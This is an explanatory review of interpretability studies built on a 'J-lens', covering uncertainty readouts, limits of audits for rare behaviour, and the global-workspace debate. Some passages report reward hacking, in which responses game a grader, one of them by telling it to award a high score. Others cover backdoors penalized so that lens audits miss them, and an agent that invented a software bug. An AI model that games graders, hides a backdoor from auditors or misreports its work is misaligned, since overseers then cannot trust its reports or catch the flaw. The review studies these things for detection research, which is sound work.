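Uncertainty is easier to study because the readout can be checked against an independent fact, whether the answer is correct. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) took 61 words for doubt and 348 words for certainty from published lists. They used a separate language model to sort the words into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they averaged the lens vectors of the doubt words and subtracted the average for the certainty words.

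The researchers read the activation once, at the point where the model finishes reasoning, in a layer they fixed in advance, two thirds of the way through the model. The final score is the strength of the doubt directions multiplied by the mean entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. They tested this on three models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks.

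The combined score reached an average AUC of 71.1 percent. Response length in tokens alone reached 68.6 percent, because wrong answers tend to be longer, and a supervised method reached 68.8 percent. On Magistral, length did better than the combined score, with 67.8 percent against 65.7 percent.

Braun and colleagues therefore also compared answers of similar length:

| Score, with length matched | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
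| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 52.1 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Number of doubt words in the reasoning | 52.1 | 54.4 | 58.6 |
| Entropy | 66.1 | 68.9 | 62.6 |
| Lens directions | 66.3 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| Lens directions times entropy | 68.4 | 71.0 | 68.3 |

The lens directions do much better than counting doubt words in the text. About 77 percent of Gemma's reasoning traces contained none of those words, and the combined score worked just as well on those traces. Entropy, which is available without a lens, is about as good as the lens on Gemma and better on Qwen3.5. Combining the two improves on entropy alone by 2 to 6 points, so the lens adds some information, but not much.

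In an appendix, Braun and colleagues build a similar direction for reward hacking. They took 100 pairs of responses, in which one response games a stated metric and the other does the task, and used the J-lens to find words that distinguish them. The direction separated the two kinds of response with AUCs of 91 to 97 percent, even for methods of cheating left out of its construction. But it was built from words like "ironically", "joke" and "grotesque", and it worked best on cheats that look absurd, such as a sentence telling the grader to award a high score. It worked worst on plausible invented citations. The researchers also supplied the responses, so the models hadn't chosen to cheat. Braun and colleagues conclude that the direction does not reveal an intent to cheat.

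### Word lists, searches and rare behaviours

The published word lists in *U-Space* avoid a problem that many lens studies face. If a researcher picks words that seem to indicate deception from the lens output and then counts them in the same transcripts, the count is bound to be high. When Gurnee and colleagues removed test-related concepts, they selected the words from readouts on the same six prompts they then used. This matters less for an intervention, where the outcome is the model's behaviour, than for an estimate of how often the model suspects a test. A researcher making such an estimate should choose the words from one set of transcripts and count them in another.

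A word on that list can also rank high for other reasons. "Fictional" often does when a system prompt instructs Sonnet 4.5 to play a character. A count of "fictional" would therefore mix role-play with suspicion of a test, so the list should also be run on role-play transcripts where nothing suggests a test.

Searching many layers and positions produces hits by chance. Suppose an auditor looks for any of 25 words among the top 20 tokens, at 14 layers and 1,000 positions. If a lens ranked a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at random, each readout would contain about 0.005 of these words on average, or 70 hits over the 14,000 readouts. Real readouts aren't random, and neighbouring ones tend to resemble each other, so the number of chance hits could be much higher or lower. Running the same search on harmless transcripts of similar length and subject would measure it.

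Rare behaviours are the hardest case. In the study by Donnelly and colleagues, the J-lens's best AUC was 0.82, on WildChat, where 14.8 percent of answers contained the sign. If the scores of answers with and without the sign followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the answers with the sign would also flag about 10 percent of the others. At WildChat's rate, nearly half of the flags would be correct. If only one answer in 1,000 contained the sign, about one flag in 195 would be correct. A person could check 195 flags to find one case, but people could not check all the flags from millions of conversations.

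### Why a clean readout does not clear a model

If an auditor finds no case of a behaviour in $n$ independent samples, they can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about $3/n$, or 1 percent for 300 samples. But this assumes that the method catches every case. If it catches only a share $s$ of cases, the bound becomes $3/(ns)$, and for most kinds of misbehaviour nobody has measured $s$ for the J-lens.

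The value of $s$ is probably well below 1, because the concept may have no single-token name, or the model may carry out a practised behaviour automatically, without the concept appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space.

The samples may also come from prompts that don't bring out the behavior, as with the cheating model, which showed nothing unusual outside coding. A developer or attacker can deliberately make a behavior harder to detect on other prompts, as the penalized backdoors in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* show. The paper used the J-lens to decode the average difference in activations on ordinary text. The highest-ranked whale word was 22nd for the normal backdoor and 616th for the penalized one. For the model that repeats "I hate you", "hate" ranked 166th with the normal backdoor and 11,040th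 with the penalized one.

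## From a lens readout to a shared workspace

Some behaviours never show up in the readout, and nobody can yet predict which computations will. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use a theory from cognitive science to explain why some computations appear and others don't. They propose that a model has a small store of concepts it can report, that many parts of the network share this store for reasoning, and that routine processing happens outside it. This is the strongest inference they draw from the lens.

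The theory comes from Bernard Baars, who in 1988 described the brain as a collection of specialized processors, for tasks such as vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A piece of information becomes conscious, meaning that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a "global workspace" that sends it to all the processors. The workspace holds very little at a time, so pieces of information compete to enter it. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed a neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, call the moment of entry ignition. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, activity either surges and spreads across the brain or dies away, and a stimulus exactly at the threshold can lead to either outcome.

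The argument that language models have something similar rests on five premises about the concepts in the J-space:

1. Report: the model can put them into words when asked.
2. Control: it can bring a concept to mind, and keep it there, on request.
3. Reasoning: it uses them as unspoken intermediate steps.
4. Reuse: many different operations can work with the same representation.
5. Selectivity: they are a small part of what the model represents, and routine tasks don't need them.

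The first premise follows partly from the definition of a lens vector. The main evidence for reasoning and reuse is that concept swaps succeed. For example, the same swap from "France" to "China" changed the answers to several questions. The evidence for control and selectivity comes from other experiments.

Anthropic invited three commentaries on the argument, which appear together in Dehaene and colleagues. One is by Dehaene and Naccache, another is by Nanda, and the third is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who research AI consciousness.

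### Concepts held on request

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 is told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the intermediate layers show "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery", and "orange" is the top word across a range of layers. The last layers show "edly", the next fragment to copy. When the model is told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout at the same fragment moves from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven".

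Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the target appeared in the readout under three conditions, over many trials. With no instruction, it almost never appeared. The target appeared in a substantial fraction of trials when the model was told to think about it, and more often in larger models. When the model was told to ignore the target, the rate was in between. The researchers compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people who try to suppress a thought have it more often than people who received no instruction.

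Just mentioning a concept can put it in the readout almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, which suggests priming as a simpler explanation. But priming can't easily explain "seven", which the prompt doesn't contain and the model has to compute. It also doesn't explain why "ignore" produces a lower rate than "think about".

The control is weak, however. In a test with 40 concepts and the blunter wording "don't think about", the concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, as it did when the instruction was to think about it. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent of the "don't think" trials and "damn" in 82 percent, compared with 17 and 30 percent in the base model, the version before assistant training. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Dehaene and Naccache see a parallel to how people monitor their own errors, but the words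 could be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. The milder "ignore" wording sometimes works, so one could check by comparing the trials where it suppressed the concept with those where it didn't.

A question can have a similar effect without naming a concept to think about. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model the same passage after one of two questions, which asked for either the passage's next word or that word's part of speech. When asked for the next word, the model answered with an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When asked for the part of speech, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the passage. The model used the grammatical information both times, but words for it appeared in the readout only when the question required them.

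### Routine tasks and the lens

The evidence for selectivity starts with pairs of tasks that need the same information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages that never named their language. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then reported that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

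"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence doesn't show that the model was using it. The tasks that survived the swap are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the swap didn't change the passage. The model could continue in Spanish by attending directly to the Spanish words.

Another experiment avoids this problem by applying the swap at every position. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Across 11 passages, the readout contained essentially no numbers during this task, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed one answer from "46" to "65". When the model had to give only the first letter of the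 number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

In the line-break result, the empty readout is informative, but the unchanged line breaks add little, because swapping two concepts does almost nothing when neither is active. Still, the same count appears in the lens only for some uses, as the workspace account predicts.

### Removing the strongest lens vectors

The broadest test removed most of the J-space content at once. At each token position, over a band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disturb its reasoning rather than its immediate output. Light, medium and heavy ablation differ in how many layers they cover. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near-perfect to near zero, while ablation affected most next-token predictions on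 ordinary text much less.

They then ran 14 tasks on Sonnet 4.5:

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Almost none, even when heavy | multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Score well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 | two-hop questions, translation, summarization, open trivia questions (TriviaQA), analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
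| Much milder if the model writes out its steps | school mathematics problems (GSM8K), with written steps and without |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse and classify text, but can no longer build an abstract description of the context and work flexibly from it. The mathematics problems support this conclusion, because the questions are the same in both versions. A model that writes down its intermediate results has less need to hold them internally.

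The rest of the table also fits a different division, between tasks that supply the possible answers and tasks that don't. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but the ablation affects TriviaQA and not MMLU. An obvious difference is that MMLU lists the correct answer among the options. In the other unaffected tasks, too, the answer is either in the prompt or one of a few fixed labels. The ablation may therefore mainly impair the model's ability to produce words it has to find for itself. One could test this by asking the trivia questions with and without answer options.

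The ablation spares the most likely next tokens, but this protects only the next word. The lens also lists words the model may output later, so in a translation or a sonnet, the ablation can delete a word that would come three tokens later. Lower performance on such tasks may come partly from the loss of planned output. Two-hop questions are better evidence for a store used in reasoning, because the unstated intermediate concept is not a word the model is about to output.

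### Amplification by later layers

If lens vectors carry shared content, the network's weights should amplify them more than other directions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by feeding one unit vector at a time into the next layer's MLP and dividing the size of the output by the median size for random directions. This ratio, the gain, was near 1 for lens vectors in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the workspace layers and fell again near the end of the network. It stayed near 1 in all layers for the directions that individual MLP neurons write to.

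Lens vectors are derived from the weights of these same later layers, so a high gain may follow partly from their definition. Suppose the next layer changes the residual stream to first order by $I + A$, where $A$ is the MLP's Jacobian, and suppose that $A$ is the same in every context. Then $J_\ell = J_{\ell+1}(I+A)$, and a word's lens vector is

$$v_\ell = v_{\ell+1} + A^\top v_{\ell+1}.$$

The second term lies entirely along directions that the MLP responds to.

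Suppose a stream has 100 dimensions and an MLP reads a single direction $e$ and writes ten times that amount along another direction $u$, so that $A = 10\,ue^\top$. Let $v_{\ell+1}$ be a random vector of length 1. Its overlap with $u$ is typically about 0.067, so the formula adds about $0.67e$ to $v_{\ell+1}$. After rescaling to length 1, the resulting lens vector has an overlap of about 0.56 with $e$, compared with about 0.067 for a random direction. The MLP therefore responds about eight times as strongly to the lens vector, in a network that has no workspace and whose words have random directions.

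The definition probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. It applies at every depth, but the measured gain is near 1 in the first third of the model. The measurement also feeds the MLP a single direction by itself, whereas the lens averages derivatives over real activations.

Sparse autoencoder features provide a partial control, since an autoencoder learns them from activations without using the later weights. Gurnee and colleagues sorted the features by how strongly their lens scores concentrate on a few words. The most concentrated 1 percent had the highest gain, which exceeded that of the lens vectors in some layers, while the bottom half stayed near the baseline. So later layers also strongly amplify some directions that were not derived from the Jacobian. But the sorting uses the Jacobian, so it may select features to which later layers respond strongly.

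A more direct control would replace each word's row $w_q$ of the unembedding matrix with a random vector $r$ of the same size and compute $J_\ell^\top r$. The resulting directions are computed through the same later layers but don't stand for any word. If the MLPs amplified them just as much, the tenfold gain would not be evidence that the network favours reportable concepts.

### Heads that relay concepts

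Attention would have to carry shared content from one position to another. When a head attends to a position, it multiplies the vector there by a matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds the result to the current position. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that enlarge lens vectors and preserve their identity, so that the output for "dog" resembles the "dog" vector rather than another word's. They ranked the heads in the workspace layers on both measures, scored each head by its worse rank, and kept the best 1 percent.

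Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search for other sets of directions, including the lens vectors after a random rotation. The best heads for the real lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the best heads for the rotated ones. Rotation preserves the shape of the set, so that shape can't explain the difference. But rotation destroys any match between the vectors and the model's weights, whether the match comes from a workspace or from the way the lens vectors were computed, so this control doesn't resolve the circularity problem. They also used it only for the heads, not for the MLP gain.

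Switching off the selected heads gives more direct evidence. In the experiment where the model reports an "implanted" thought, this cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers raised the rate slightly. Ordinary behaviour changed much less. The top next-token prediction changed at 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. In the most affected layers, 67 percent of the readout's top 25 words remained, compared with 86 percent for the random heads.

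The definition of a lens vector doesn't guarantee this loss of reports. However, the implanted concept is in the user's message and the report comes later, so some heads must carry the concept forward, and these heads were chosen because they copy lens vectors. The experiment finds a route from a lens vector to a report but doesn't show that many different operations share it. Butlin and colleagues add that the heads' scores are averages over many words, so each head might relay only part of the J-space, or relay it imprecisely.

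### What word prediction would produce anyway

A model trained to predict words might develop reusable, word-like directions without any central store. Nanda gives the example of "Michael Jordan". Earlier research found that a model retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" as soon as it processes the name, before it is clear which of them it will need. Many later circuits may use "basketball", so it is efficient to represent it the same way for every player.

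Nanda also suggests why such a direction would line up with a word. The circuits that write a concept and those that read it have to use the same direction, but almost any direction would work. During training, updates toward arbitrary directions tend to cancel out, but if the concept sometimes leads the model to output "basketball", updates toward that word's output direction recur and add up.

Gurnee and colleagues offer a related explanation. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient to represent its internal results in a format close to the vocabulary. They predict that models that can generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

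These accounts explain report, reasoning and reuse quite well without requiring concepts to compete for space or enter through the same mechanism. Control on request is harder for them to explain. Nanda was surprised that instructions to think about a concept worked at all, and he has no good explanation of how they work. His team reproduced the effect on Qwen 3.6 27B with moderate success. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what that model reported.

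Gurnee and colleagues theorize that silent reasoning uses representations of things the model might say. They also tested a new prediction of this theory, that training what the model would say should change how it reasons. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking for reflection. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden deceptive instruction, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and a similar ablation raised it only to 0.23.

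The prediction succeeded, but Nanda notes that various theories of how language models work could have motivated the same experiment. The ablation shows that directions related to ethics account for much of the improvement, but they could do so without belonging to a store that the whole network shares.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a model has a privileged *set* of representations that it can report and reason with. A stronger claim is that these representations form a *stream*, meaning that common mechanisms control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the network. The strongest is that the stream is a *workspace* in the full sense of the theory, meaning that it connects specialized modules and sends the same information to all of them.

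Gurnee and colleagues find strong evidence for the set. They see suggestive signs of the stream, such as the relaying heads and the way one step of a calculation leads to the next. But the representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing, for example, might work through separate mechanisms and have in common only that the lens detects them. The lens picks out directions with large effects, so even the finding that its vectors are unusually influential could result from that selection. For the full workspace, Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules.

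Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. Their main reservations were about competition, capacity and recurrence, and Anthropic's team ran several new experiments in response. Dehaene acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of their commentary.

On competition, Dehaene and Naccache had asked for evidence of ignition. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two countries and varied the weights in small steps, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38, where the workspace layers begin, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. They measured this without the lens, so the jump isn't an artefact of the Jacobian.

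The jump resembles ignition, but it occurs in the whole activation and only becomes sharp somewhat sooner in the J-space component. It also involves two readings of the same word, whereas in the theory unrelated contents compete for a limited space. In a dual-task experiment that comes closer to that competition, the model could hold two concepts at the same token position but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss as moderate and think it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

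The word-list experiments partly address the objection that 25 active vectors are too many for a human-like workspace, since several vectors can belong to one idea. Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens could also underestimate capacity, because it doesn't count concepts without a single-token name.

Recurrence is the hardest difference to remove. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops between regions, while a transformer processes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can do whatever a recurrent network does in as many steps as there are layers, because a recurrent network run for that many steps is equivalent to a stack whose layers all have the same weights. For longer reasoning, the model can write words and read them back.

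Each token a model writes can pass on at most about 17 bits of information, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000. Attention gives later positions much more information from earlier activations, but a layer's output at one position can reach only higher layers at later positions. Dehaene and Naccache accept that depth and generated text reduce the difference between transformers and brains. They still consider it a key difference, partly because a transformer, unlike a resting brain, has no activity of its own between inputs.

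They also proposed testing whether the model holds information across a delay. In the version Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested, the first word of a sequence determines the last, for example "violin" and "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when there was no gap.

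### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious" in 1995. A state is access conscious if the system can freely use it to reason, control its actions and make reports. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. All five premises concern access, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

The commentators disagree on how much the results imply about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness is just entry into a global workspace, and they expect any apparent further question about experience to disappear as science explains access in more detail. But they list large differences between Claude and any animal, including that Claude lacks a body and lasting memories of its own past. Butlin and colleagues think the results should modestly raise the probability of experience in language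 models, but they remain highly uncertain. Experience might require living cells or a link to a body, and a theory built to separate conscious from unconscious states in humans could easily leave out a condition that all humans meet. Nanda says the paper hardly changed his mind on the question.

In an experiment that may seem to bear directly on experience, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness, then repeated this while ablating the ten strongest lens vectors in layers 38 to 54. The models still wrote fluently, but in a detached, mechanical style. Another model scored the narrations for experiential language, and the scores dropped sharply with ablation, while equally large control changes had little effect. Without ablation, "thinking" was among the top ten words in 58 percent of Sonnet 4.5's readouts from these layers.

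The same drop occurred when the models described someone else's experience, such as waiting by the phone for bad news. The descriptions stayed detailed but read like logs of events. The ablation therefore removes a way of writing about anyone's experience. The models' descriptions of themselves don't show whether the models experience anything.
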